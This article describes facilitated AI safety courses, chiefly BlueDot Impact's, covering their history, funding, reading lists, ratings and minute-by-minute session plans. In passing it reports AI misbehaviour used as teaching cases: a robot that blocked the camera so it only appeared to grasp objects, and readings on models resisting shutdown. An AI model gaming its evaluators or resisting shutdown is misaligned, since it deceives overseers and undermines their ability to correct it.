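# Facilitated reading-and-discussion courses on AI safety

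## What these courses are and how they began

A facilitated reading-and-discussion course on AI safety is a short course in which a small group reads the same texts each week or day and then meets to discuss them with someone who knows the field. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Most courses are free and run online. The best documented ones come from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. It now calls its courses the main entry point into the field.

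### One unit of a course

Courses are divided into units. In the late 2026 version of BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a unit takes about five hours. Participants first spend two to three hours alone, reading the set texts and then completing a written pre-session exercise. They then join a two-hour video call with about eight peers. This group, called a cohort, usually has five to eight people and takes the whole course together. A facilitator runs the call from a session plan, a timed list of activities and discussion prompts, and does not lecture. BlueDot describes all its facilitators as AI safety experts who answer technical questions, challenge participants' assumptions and connect the readings to current work at laboratories.

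The course has six units, 30 hours in all, which people can take at one a week or one a day. The daily version leaves only hours between units, so participants have much less time to look up a claim that bothered them or read a critic of the text they have just discussed. Anyone who roughly understands how developers train large language models can apply. The topics include alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour) and control (limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could do).

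Most people start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which has five units and takes 25 hours. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The course requires no technical background, and recent cohorts have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. It covers how fast AGI might arrive, what could go wrong, what incentives companies and governments face, and what strategies people have proposed. BlueDot Impact also runs facilitated courses on biosecurity and on AI governance, the laws and institutions that might steer the technology.

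### From a reading group to a course

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group whose members read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it. Newcomers lacked the background to follow the conversation, could not tell whether they needed to know machine learning, and did not come back. Experienced members kept having to explain the same basic concepts, and attendance stayed low.

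Beginners elsewhere were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. The forum's posts were unsorted, and an amateur could not tell the important ones from half-formed ideas. Conversations took up a great deal of researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask an expert basic questions.

In November 2020 one of the Cambridge organisers discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge who worked on the foundations of the alignment problem. Ngo offered to write a curriculum, which was at first meant to prepare newcomers to join the local group. A pilot ran from January to March 2021 with ten participants, all leaders of AI safety groups in various countries. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, each facilitated a cohort of five for seven weeks. The organisers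 wanted to test the reading list and prepare the participants to facilitate later rounds. Because the participants were already committed to the field, their approval was little evidence of how a sceptic would respond to the curriculum.

The organisers opened a second round to the public in late May 2021. One of them expected about 50 applications, but their later accounts put the number received at 230, 258 or 268. Lockdowns at the time may explain part of the interest. The organisers accepted 168 participants and recruited 28 facilitators. They ranked everyone by prior knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, and used the ranking to group people with similar backgrounds.

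The summer round began with a seven-week learning phase. Each week, participants did about two hours of reading and then met for an hour and a half in cohorts of about five. Some cohorts replaced the last three weeks of technical reading with a short curriculum on governance. In the optional project phase that followed, participants spent around ten hours over four weeks on a project of their choice. The round also included five question-and-answer events with researchers and two social events.

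The AI safety programme took its format from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. EA Cambridge, which ran the programme, was part of this movement, and the movement's local groups already ran introductory seminars, called the EA Fellowship, in which small groups read and discussed its ideas. The organisers soon planned similar programmes on alternative proteins, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security. Effective altruists had for some years promoted AI risk as one of the world's most pressing problems, and many early applicants had already read a book or some blog posts on the subject.

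One of two early objections to the course came from researchers who had taught themselves from the original papers and doubted that serious people needed anything else. One of BlueDot's founders later agreed that someone willing to work the problem out from first principles would probably make a good researcher. But the founder argued that even very able people lose a lot of time building their own syllabus and may never find the most important texts, and that a growing field needs more people than self-study supplies. This does not fully answer the objection, because people who have to sort good papers from bad ones get practice in judging them, and a curated reading list does much of that sorting in advance.

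The other objection was that a course about AGI would inspire some people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety. They later added that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had drawn so much attention to AGI that a course could add little more. The founder who describes this exchange concedes that the answer did not satisfy everyone.

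The organisers split the third round, planned for January to March 2022, into a technical track and a governance track. Later that year the course team separated from EA Cambridge and announced its own organisation, BlueDot Impact, so that it could work only on courses. Its stated purpose was to increase the number of people working "in an informed way" on pressing global problems. The next alignment course, from February to April 2023, had eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, and took around four hours a week.

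BlueDot has since shortened the courses and separated the projects from them. *Technical AI Safety* ends with the last discussion, and people who finish it can apply for a separate 30-hour project course with a weekly mentor. The hours of reading and discussion have hardly changed. The 2021 course took about 25 hours, at three and a half hours a week for seven weeks, and *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours now. Meetings now last two hours instead of 90 minutes, but cohorts have grown from five people to around eight, so each participant has less time to speak. Even before allowing for the facilitator's speaking time, an equal share per person has fallen from 18 minutes to 15.

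### Scale and money

All the figures for BlueDot's size come from BlueDot itself. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives 400 participants for the first course of 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. In 2025 BlueDot began starting new courses every month, and by late 2026 it put the total at over 10,000. But its *AGI Strategy* page lists both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained, and a summary on the same website still gave 5,000 in July 2026. BlueDot does not say alongside these totals whether "trained" includes people who started a course but did not finish, and someone who took two courses may be counted twice. BlueDot has grown on any reading of these figures, but the totals are only approximate.

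BlueDot's funding grew faster than its staff. BlueDot reports that it raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and $71 million in total by late 2026. In mid-2026, BlueDot Impact's *Work with us* described a team of seven that planned to grow to 20. By the autumn, the organisation had moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco and planned to reach 50 within twelve months. The way it described itself also changed. The 2022 announcement described courses that gave people knowledge, a community and a view of career options. On its 2026 course page, BlueDot says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for promising participants during a course, introduce them to employers and make small grants to those who want to start something. For some participants, the discussion group is therefore also a place where a future employer or funder might notice them.

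### Other providers

The nearest equivalent is the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and advocacy. The course follows a textbook by CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks. In the 2024 round, participants read for two to three hours a week and joined a weekly two-hour call led by a facilitator. The first of the nine calls was for introductions, and the other eight covered the book. Participants then worked on individual projects for four weeks, with weekly meetings for feedback. One project CAIS suggested was a critique of claims about AI safety that the participant disagreed with. In a similar spirit, one of the 2025 projects that CAIS staff singled out for praise examined whether AI systems reason at all, a question that critics of the field often discuss.

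The textbook also covers a wider range of risks than loss of control. It draws on older disciplines such as safety engineering, economics and game theory, so participants learn about AI risk partly through ideas developed for other purposes and tested elsewhere. The course had taught over 500 students by June 2025, according to *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025), a mailing-list announcement. The most recent cohort with published dates ran from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026, according to *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025), which was addressed to political scientists whom CAIS hoped to recruit.

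Smaller providers use a similar format. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundamentals Program* has weekly readings and meetings on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its autumn 2026 round runs from 20 November to 21 December and takes about five hours a week. The *Better Futures Fellowship* pairs five weeks of discussion with a four-week project. Its organisers report more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators over eleven earlier rounds of AI safety courses.

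Student and local groups often build on BlueDot's materials. The *Intro to AI Safety Seminar (Spring 2026)* (2026) adapts two of BlueDot's curricula to an eight-week university programme. In Christchurch, New Zealand, students used BlueDot's readings for an eight-week in-person course attended by about nine people a week, most of them computer science students. The organiser turned BlueDot's facilitation notes into slides and used them to guide conversation. The course took him or a colleague roughly 150 hours in total. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week programme run by the student group MIT AI Alignment, has small sections that meet weekly with teaching assistants. Unlike the standard format, it requires no work between meetings.

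Self-paced courses have no facilitator and no cohort. BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI* takes 90 minutes on any device. CAIS now directs visitors to its textbook website towards a free course on Coursera, an online teaching platform. The course abridges and updates *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) in three modules. A self-paced course can reach any number of people at almost no extra cost, but most people don't finish. One of BlueDot's founders put completion at around 20 per cent for large open online courses and at 75 to 80 per cent for BlueDot's own. Weekly meetings with other people probably explain part of the gap, but BlueDot's participants also had to apply and be accepted, and people who do that are more likely to finish any course. The comparison cannot separate the two causes.

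### Learning a framing and learning to criticise it

The organisers have always said that they want participants to think for themselves. In the 2022 announcement, they promised a chance to engage "deeply and critically with the literature". But they also wanted participants to share a way of thinking about the field. One founder has described a curriculum as a way to frame a field's problems as its designer sees them, so that others can quickly adopt that view. The same founder has argued that a field forms when many people think about a problem within broadly the same framework.

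Teaching a text's framing is different from teaching students to critique it. The framing is the set of assumptions the text starts from, such as which risks matter and which questions are worth asking. Critique means judging whether the text's evidence and reasoning support its claims. The MIT curriculum, for example, covers forecasts based on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A student who has learned the framing can explain the measure, describe its rapid growth and say why that growth worries people. A student who has learned to critique will also ask how the testers chose the tasks, whether those tasks resemble ordinary work, and what justifies using the trend to predict a date for AGI.

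People cannot fairly judge an argument they have misunderstood, so an introductory course has good reason to spend much of its time on exposition. But understanding an argument may not teach people to critique it, and twenty-five hours leave little room for both aims, which need different course designs. To pass on a framing, an organiser wants readings that share a vocabulary and build on one another, a facilitator who clears up confusion, and a check on whether participants can restate the ideas accurately. Practice in critique needs readings that contradict each other, time to trace claims back to their evidence, a facilitator who is willing to leave a dispute open, and a check that asks participants what is wrong with an argument they have not seen before.

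What a course needs to cover also depends on who applies. BlueDot aims *AGI Strategy* at people who already doubt that AI companies have a serious plan, and promises that they will leave with "an opinion on which threats matter". Many of the Christchurch organiser's students came out of a general interest in AI and did not know why anyone worried about its safety. The organiser found that BlueDot's readings spent too little time on that question, probably because BlueDot's own applicants had already settled it. The team that launched CAIS's earlier course on machine learning safety similarly complained that most of the teaching material then available assumed readers unusually open to the idea that AI could threaten human survival.

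A course that starts from a shared premise can teach people to examine the arguments others build on it, or to argue skilfully from the premise without ever examining it. The outcome depends on the readings, the prompts, how facilitators respond to disagreement, and whether anyone checks at the end that participants can examine such arguments.

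## How the reading lists are chosen and revised

Richard Ngo designed the first curriculum, and BlueDot's staff have rewritten it several times since. For each unit, they decide what participants should learn, find texts that teach it, and write exercises on those texts. They then ask participants to rate the readings and replace the ones with low ratings.

### From an objective to a text

One of BlueDot's founders advises course designers to write clear learning objectives for every unit, stating what participants should know or be able to do by the end, and to tell participants how each text serves those objectives. The founder also recommends Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning tasks from recalling facts up to evaluating and creating. Lower-level objectives suit a course that passes on a framing, while practice in critique needs higher-level ones.

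In 2024 BlueDot Impact gave each unit a guiding question. The question for mechanistic interpretability was how we might understand what goes on inside an AI model, which a participant could answer fully by describing the techniques. The second unit's question was what people need to do to make AI systems do what we want, "and why is this difficult?" A participant who suspected that it was easy would have had to dispute the question's premise.

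Ngo built his list from existing texts, partly because he had no time to write many new ones. An earlier project called RAISE had tried to write its own AI safety course and failed, and its organiser later concluded that using existing texts made a course far easier to produce. BlueDot kept Ngo's approach but wrote its own explainers where staff could find nothing suitable. One covered scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too complex for a person to check unaided. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Adam Jones's published review of that round for BlueDot, reports that participants particularly liked this explainer (Jones, 2024). By the June round, which Jones also reviewed, staff had written much more of their own material. This gives newcomers a consistent vocabulary, but it also means they learn more of the field through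 the organisers' wording.

BlueDot Impact gets most of its advice from people in the AI safety field. In 2024, the page for its *AI Alignment Course*, then offered under the AI Safety Fundamentals brand, credited the curriculum to work with experts at OpenAI and the University of Cambridge. For its 2025 redesign, BlueDot interviewed more than 50 experts and set out to hire a specialist to design and run each course. Such experts can keep a reading list accurate and current, but they are less likely than outsiders to notice an assumption that everyone in the field shares.

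### Exercises on the readings

Ngo offered two pre-session exercises a week and asked participants to choose one. In 2024, for some exercises, participants researched a topic and prepared to explain it to a partner in the next session. Participants often named these among their favourites, and some said having to explain the topic made them do the work.

For the June 2024 round, BlueDot added self-marked comprehension exercises to each week of reading. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that participants liked the exercises, which partly met a demand for graded quizzes. Participants can answer such questions correctly without having a view on whether the text is right.

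Exercises now take up much of the preparation. For its 2026 unit on training safer models, BlueDot Impact allots three hours and 25 minutes of work before the call, but only about an hour and a half of that is reading. This gives participants time to practise critique if the exercises include it.

### Three versions of the technical course

Ngo published his curriculum in late 2021 for the round that began in January 2022. The table compares its topics with those of BlueDot's 2024 alignment course, as revised in June, and the 2026 *Technical AI Safety* course.

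| Unit | Ngo, 2022 round | BlueDot, 2024 | BlueDot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning (optional) | – | – |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | AI and the years ahead | The technical challenge with AI |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | What is AI alignment? | Training safer models |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback | Detecting danger |
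| 4 | Learning from humans | Scalable oversight | Understanding AI |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Robustness, unlearning and control | Minimising harm |
| 6 | Other paradigms for safety work | Mechanistic interpretability | Start contributing |
| 7 | AI governance | Technical governance approaches | – |
| 8 | Projects | Contributing to AI safety | – |
| 9–12 | – | Project work | – |

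Ngo spent roughly the first half of his course on the reasons for worrying about AGI and the second half on proposed solutions. By 2024 those reasons took up about two units, and in 2026 they mostly fit into one. Some of that material has moved to another course, *AGI Strategy*, which BlueDot strongly recommends taking first but does not require. The technical units now cover particular methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

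Some revisions had practical causes. In a note on the June 2024 changes, BlueDot Impact explained that it had dropped the introductory week on machine learning because participants confused it with the icebreaker session. It moved the essential material into week 1. It also added a unit on robustness (resisting deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and control. It did so because participants had asked for some of these topics, the governance unit was too full, and most of BlueDot's other courses already had eight sessions. Jones later considered dropping control because later units did not build on it and there were few good texts on it, but BlueDot still lists it among the main topics.

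BlueDot Impact's staff are still revising the 2026 course. In another copy of the outline, they put interpretability before the unit on testing, add a part on monitoring AI in use, and drop Google DeepMind from the companies whose safety tests participants can study.

BlueDot also allows less time for each text than Ngo did. Ngo's required items averaged 28 minutes, excluding week 4, for which his published timings are incomplete. BlueDot's averaged about 23 minutes across five of the 2024 units, and average about 12 in the first four units of 2026. These are organisers' estimates, and participants have often found them too low. One wrote in *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), a personal blog, that the reading took much longer than the advertised two to three hours a week because it often needed extra context. BlueDot's own estimates also vary between copies of the 2026 list. BlueDot Impact's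 *Unit 2* gives 35 minutes for three texts on RLHF, while another copy gives 15 for the same three.

### How much of the reading is research

Ngo's list is the clearest about what people had to read, because he specified sections as well as titles. He let participants who already knew a text substitute one from the further readings. Weeks 1 to 7 had 28 required entries, each counted once here by its form. A chapter or a set of sections counts as an excerpt, a lecture as a video, and a research paper as a whole paper only if Ngo assigned all of it. Everything else counts as an essay, blog post or explainer.

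By that rule the list had 14 essays, blog posts and explainers, ten excerpts, two whole research papers and one video. The remaining entry, on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring someone's goals from their behaviour), had different material for readers who already knew the subject and those who did not.

The 2022 course required one whole conventional machine learning paper, with a method and experiments. Ngo allowed 40 minutes for this paper, *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. The other whole paper, *Zoom In*, is an illustrated article about the circuits inside neural networks. Participants also read part of a paper on summarising books, and for three other research projects they read a blog post instead of the paper. A blog post usually presents the main result clearly but leaves out much of what a critic would need, such as details of the comparison or failed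 runs.

In 2024 participants may have read more original research. Five of the eight required items in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* and *Unit 4* share their titles with research papers, and a couple of facilitators told BlueDot that they wanted easier texts than the papers it had chosen on scalable oversight. But BlueDot lists only titles and a total time, which was 100 minutes for the four items on scalable oversight, so it is unclear whether participants had to read those papers in full.

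By 2026, a participant who kept to the timetable could not read many papers in full. One block of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* allots 25 minutes for three items. One item has the same title as a Google DeepMind paper of well over a hundred pages, so participants must be reading a summary or a few pages of it. In 2024 BlueDot required *Constitutional AI*, a paper on training a model with feedback from another model, but it has since made the paper optional.

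BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, on testing, sends participants to original documents. Those who choose Anthropic get the company's safety policy and two system cards, which are its published reports on how it tested particular models. They have an hour for these and an exercise, which is enough time to look up one claim and see what evidence the company offers for it.

### What the ratings select for

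Participants rate each text out of five on the course website and can add a comment. In March 2024 the required texts averaged 4.35 over 6,118 ratings, and 91 per cent of the texts averaged above 4. Videos were rated highest, at about 4.5. The lowest-rated items were an article on the chip maker Nvidia and *What is mechanistic interpretability?*, both at 3.7. In June the texts averaged above 4 in every unit except the second, which covers what alignment is. Jones thought that unit also did poorly at meeting its learning objectives, and that the objectives were unclear.

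In response to the low scores, Jones removed the Nvidia article and put out a call for a better introduction to interpretability. BlueDot Impact's later 2024 list, *Unit 6*, requires a different introduction and makes the unpopular one optional. Jones had already looked for substitutes for the other two lowest-scoring texts and found none that taught the same points, so a poor text can stay on the list if nobody has written a better one.

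Almost all the very low ratings in March came from people who found a text too easy or too hard. The two complaints were about equally common and often concerned the same text. Jones concluded that the difficulty was about right and that BlueDot did not need to split the course by technical skill. This is reasonable for a small number of complaints, though a text can be about right on average and still be too easy for one group and too hard for another.

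In June 2024 the interpretability unit had the highest ratings of any unit, but it also drew the most complaints in the end-of-course survey. Several participants found the texts very hard, and more than one wanted to spread them over two sessions. People who gave up on a difficult text may never have rated it, so the high average could come mainly from those who finished it. People might also have rated a text highly because they enjoyed its technical depth, and then complained about how long it took.

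These ratings favour texts that are clear, well produced and pitched at the reader's level. Participants praised videos for being accessible, refreshing their memory and clearing up confusion, which are good reasons to keep a video in an introductory course. But beginners are poorly placed to rate an argument, because they can't mark a text down for ignoring the main objection if they have never met it. Applicants who already worry about AI may also be readier to accept a weak argument for worrying.

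One participant in March gave an article a very low rating with the comment "This just wasn't super convincing?" Jones listed it among the feedback that was hard to act on and added that many others had found the article convincing, though that does not show its argument was sound. The comment gave no reason, but BlueDot could have asked that reader which step of the argument had failed, or asked everyone else to look for a faulty step.

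In the June round, Jones treated higher ratings as better as long as participants still met the learning objectives. If the objective is to explain a technique, a popular but one-sided explainer meets both conditions. A text with a flaw for participants to find might give them better practice in critique, but it would probably get lower ratings.

### Readings that disagree

BlueDot requires some texts that dispute popular ideas in the field. In the 2024 interpretability unit, for example, participants read *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which lists ways the research might reduce risk, and then *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

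The critical text in the 2026 version, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, is the essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The earlier critique has become optional, as has *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. The required list includes an item on Nanda and "the race to read AI minds", so participants who skip the optional texts could read about him without learning of his doubts. Most participants probably do skip them. In March 2024 few optional texts had more than 20 recorded readers, although some people may have read them without marking them as read.

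The unit on testing, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, also includes dissent in its required reading. Participants read *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* and then a text on whether models that resist being shut down are trying to preserve themselves or are confused by ambiguous instructions. This is good material for critique because readers have to consider what evidence would distinguish two explanations of the same behaviour. A sceptical text on whether companies' tests measure the risk of bioweapons at all is optional. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a critique of the kind of safety policy that Anthropic had adopted, was also optional in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* of 2024.

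All of these texts question a method or a finding. Dissent from the central claim, that advanced AI could escape human control with catastrophic results, is much harder to find. *Unit 2* of BlueDot Impact's 2024 course, which made the main case for this claim, had seven required texts and 20 optional ones, and none of the 27 titles indicates an argument against it. The same is true of the ten texts in *Unit 1*, which opened BlueDot Impact's 2026 course. Titles are a rough guide, and some of these authors do weigh objections, but neither list included a text whose purpose was to argue the other side.

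Other BlueDot Impact courses require participants to read more arguments about fundamentals. In *Unit 1* of a more advanced course, they read Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, alongside Paul Christiano's *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky and Christiano both take the danger seriously but disagree about how bad the odds are and why. *Unit 1* of *AGI Strategy* requires *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, an essay that criticizes the safety field's attraction to central control.

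Ngo revised one week of his list after a former participant objected to it. He had made optional a text that asks whether people would build AI systems with goals at all, and the participant pointed out that the week's required readings now took large-scale goals for granted. The participant had once believed that any advanced AI must pursue goals, and had learned otherwise only from a reading on the course. Ngo agreed that the question mattered, said the difficulty was finding a satisfactory text, and swapped in sections of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Those sections address the question explicitly, though from one side. They examine what it would mean for an AI system to have goals in a worrying sense and give reasons to expect such systems.

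### The removal of agent foundations

Participants can rate only what is on the list, so ratings are a poor way to find out what is missing. One topic BlueDot dropped is agent foundations, which tries to describe mathematically how an agent that is part of the world could reason and act. Ngo had given it about half a week. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* describes it as an alternative to the governance week in the early 2023 round, and BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* lists it as a separate unit. It has no unit in the 2024 course.

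The best documented complaint about the removal came from someone who gave it as one reason for wanting to build a separate course on conceptual alignment research. They still called BlueDot's decision reasonable, because slow theoretical work is less pressing if AGI might arrive soon, and many beginners would leave such a week wondering why they had sat through it. In his reply, one of BlueDot's founders encouraged the proposed course, asked what participants would need to know beforehand, and suggested asking three to five experts which parts of the subject mattered most and which texts they would recommend. He did not defend the change or express regret about it.

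A facilitator on the June 2024 round made the related criticism that the techniques in the course did not help people see how to solve the fundamental problems of alignment. Jones reported this but did not respond to it. That December, Jones (2024) published a guide to research areas the course had left out, beginning with developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training. He explained that an eight-week part-time course could not cover everything in such a fast-moving field.

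## What happens in a discussion session, minute by minute

Participants prepare for the live discussion with readings and exercises. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) sets out every session of the alignment course that began in March 2024. The unit 2 session, "What is AI safety?", is a good one to follow from start to finish because it includes both of BlueDot's standard activities, think-pair-share and teach-swap-explain.

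This is the cohort's third meeting. In the first, an 80-minute icebreaker, participants introduced themselves, talked in pairs for six minutes at a time and agreed on rules for later discussions, such as how to show that they wanted to speak. In the second, they acted out a scenario in which only they knew that a secretive company would release a very powerful AI within 24 hours.

The table shows how BlueDot divides the 110 minutes of the unit 2 session. Its last column gives the minutes in each part that have no timer.

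| Starts at | Part | Length | Alone | In pairs | Whole group | No timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Open questions | 15 | 7 | – | 8 | – |
| 0:15 | Common arguments | 35 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| 0:50 | Break | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| 0:55 | Case studies | 40 | – | 14 | 23 | 3 |
| 1:35 | Wrap-up | 15 | 5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| | Total | 110 | 20 | 24 | 51 | 10 |

### The document, the timers and the rooms

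Participants join a Zoom call and open their cohort's Google Doc. The facilitator copies the activities into it just before the session, because BlueDot's staff keep revising the template during the course. For each writing task, the document has a table with a row for every participant, so all eight can write at the same time, read each other's answers and comment on them.

The facilitator starts a timer in the document for each step, but the timings are flexible. After some participants in March 2024 said that sessions felt rushed, Jones and his colleagues cut less important steps and reminded facilitators to use their judgement about when to move on. A facilitator who wrote a guide for BlueDot Impact describes changing the timers when a discussion is going well.

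For work in pairs, the facilitator opens breakout rooms, which are private video rooms within the main call. The facilitator can visit each room and message all the rooms at once. Rooms take about a minute to close, so moving people in and out uses some of the ten untimed minutes.

### 0:00 to 0:50: questions and arguments

Participants spend the first five minutes silently writing down questions, doubts and points they took from the readings. They then spend two minutes reading what the others wrote and eight minutes discussing the main themes. The facilitator can add any unsettled questions to the next activity.

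That activity is a think-pair-share, in which people work alone, then with a partner, then with everyone. It has four steps:

1. Participants spend five minutes voting on six statements about AI, such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". BlueDot tells them to go with their gut response and not to worry about having much evidence.
2. They spend ten minutes in pairs, finding where their votes differ and working out which underlying beliefs explain the difference.
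3. The whole cohort talks for 15 minutes. One or two people start by summarising what their pair discussed.
4. Everyone spends three minutes writing down one thing they took from the activity, which could be a changed opinion or a new uncertainty.

Voting first commits each person to a position before anyone has argued for one. Working in pairs then gives people practice in tracing a disagreement to its source, which is a large part of critique, but only if the partners disagree. In March 2024, Jones found that participants in the cohorts that met earliest in the week probably agreed too much, and staff tried different statements for the later cohorts. He still thought afterwards that the statements could be more controversial.

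### 0:55 to 1:50: case studies

After the break, participants do an exercise called teach-swap-explain, in which partners teach each other and then report what they learned. Before the session, each participant picks a case in which an AI system did something its designers did not intend, and tells the cohort which one on Slack, a messaging app, so that the group covers a range of cases. Participants then write down what the designers wanted, what goal the designers gave the system and what the system did.

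They also classify the failure as outer or inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, the goal that developers specified does not capture what they wanted. In inner misalignment, the system learns a goal different from the specified one, and the difference shows when conditions change after training. BlueDot Impact's plan for the next unit links to an example of outer misalignment. Developers wanted a robot to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

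In the session, the facilitator takes two minutes to explain the activity, and participants list their cases in the document so that the facilitator can pair people who studied different ones. The rest goes as follows:

1. Teach: for seven minutes, the partner whose name comes first alphabetically explains a case without looking at notes. The learner asks questions until they could explain it from memory themselves.
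2. Swap: the facilitator sends a message to all the rooms, and the partners change roles for another seven minutes.
3. Explain: back in the main call, the facilitator picks a learner, either a volunteer or someone at random, who retells the partner's case to the group. The partner says whether the summary was accurate, and the group briefly discusses the case. The facilitator repeats this with two to four learners over 21 minutes.

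A cohort of eight brings up to eight cases, and the whole group hears at most four of them. If someone has misunderstood one of the others, only their partner hears the mistake, unless the facilitator is visiting the room. Even when the group hears a case, the person who confirms the summary is the one who may have misread it. The facilitator therefore has to know the cases well enough to correct both partners. Misunderstanding is a real risk in unit 2, because participants BlueDot Impact interviewed during the June 2024 course said that people confused inner and outer alignment.

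In the last 15 minutes, participants look back on the session. They spend five minutes writing down what they learned, what they intend to do about it, and any feedback for the facilitator and organisers. The group then spends five minutes discussing the most important points and the plan for the next session.

### The research behind the activities

BlueDot links to an article on the testing effect next to its instruction to teach without notes. The testing effect is the finding that people remember material better if they practise recalling it than if they spend the time studying it again. Christopher Rowland combined many experiments in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (2014) and found an average advantage of half a standard deviation for recall (g = 0.50). This means the average person who practised recall would score higher on a later test than about 69 per cent of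 the people who restudied.

This is good evidence for asking people to put their notes away, and weaker evidence for the activity as a whole. Everyone teaches one case from memory, but in a cohort of eight at least four people never reach the retelling stage, and the rest retell the case only once, minutes after hearing it.

BlueDot Impact's *Teach-swap-explain*, an article for course designers, gives other reasons why the activity should work. People retain information better the more mental work they do with it, and explaining a case takes more work than hearing about it. A learner's questions push the teacher towards the parts that are hardest to explain. Seven minutes leaves time for only three or four points, which is about as many as people can take in at once. The article also draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated by having choices, feeling competent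 and connecting with others. Participants choose their own case, know it better than their partner does, and need the partner to understand it.

BlueDot bases its claim that the activity is effective on high participant ratings and these general principles. It does not compare cohorts that used the activity with cohorts that did something else. Most of the people BlueDot interviewed in 2024 named teach-swap-explain and discussing statements in pairs as their favourite activities, but all the interviewees had completed the learning phase. BlueDot had also invited people who had dropped out, but none of them replied.

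Most of these principles concern understanding and remembering, so they give little reason to expect that participants will get better at judging whether a case supports the conclusion people draw from it. Whether the activity gives practice in that depends on what the learner has to retell. In unit 2, the learner explains what went wrong and how to classify it. In unit 4, on scalable oversight, BlueDot uses the same activity but also has the learner explain why the method might fail.

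### How long each person speaks

BlueDot says that teach-swap-explain gives everyone roughly equal speaking time. No published measurements test this, but the timetable allows an estimate, which can then be set against a two-hour conversation with no activities. The estimate assumes that:

- all eight participants attend, have prepared and keep to the timers;
- partners share their time in pairs equally;
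- the facilitator takes a fifth of all whole-group discussion;
- nobody speaks during the silent tasks or the ten minutes without a timer;
- the unstructured conversation lasts 120 minutes without a break, and one person speaks at a time.

In the unit 2 session, participants spend 24 minutes in pairs, so each speaks for 12. Whole-group discussion takes another 49 minutes, not counting the facilitator's two-minute explanation. The facilitator speaks for about ten of those, which leaves roughly five for each participant and brings each participant's total to about 17. In the unstructured conversation, participants share 96 minutes, or 12 each.

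People rarely share a conversation equally. Suppose instead that three talkative people take two-thirds of the participants' time whenever the whole group is talking.

| Minutes of speech per person | Unit 2 session | Unstructured two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone speaks equally | 17 | 12 |
| Each of three talkative people | 21 | 21 |
| Each of five quieter people | 15 | 6 |

The talkative people speak for as long as before, and the quieter ones speak for more than twice as long, because four people can talk at once when the cohort is in pairs. The quieter ones gain less if a talkative partner dominates the pair, but a quiet participant who gets only a third of the time in pairs would still speak for about 11 minutes, well above six.

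The result depends on cohort size. With five participants, both formats give each person about 20 minutes. With four, an unstructured conversation gives each person more, at 24 minutes against 22. This fits what Jones found when he reviewed recordings and feedback from March 2024, which was that small cohorts wanted more group discussion and large ones wanted more time in breakout rooms. BlueDot changed its training to tell facilitators they could adjust the activities to suit their cohort.

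### Sessions in 2022 and 2026

BlueDot has since described its 2022 discussion plans as just a few open-ended prompts. Its staff did not know who was doing the readings, and often did not know who had attended. If a cohort of five stayed in one conversation for the full 90 minutes and the facilitator spoke for a fifth of that time, each participant spoke for about 14 minutes on average. Participants in the larger cohorts of 2024 could speak for slightly longer than those in 2022 because they spent part of the session in pairs.

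The older format left more room for critique, because it had only a few prompts and a cohort could spend half an hour on a single objection. In the 2024 session, the longest open discussion lasts 15 minutes and has to cover six statements. A facilitator can extend it only by taking time from the case studies.

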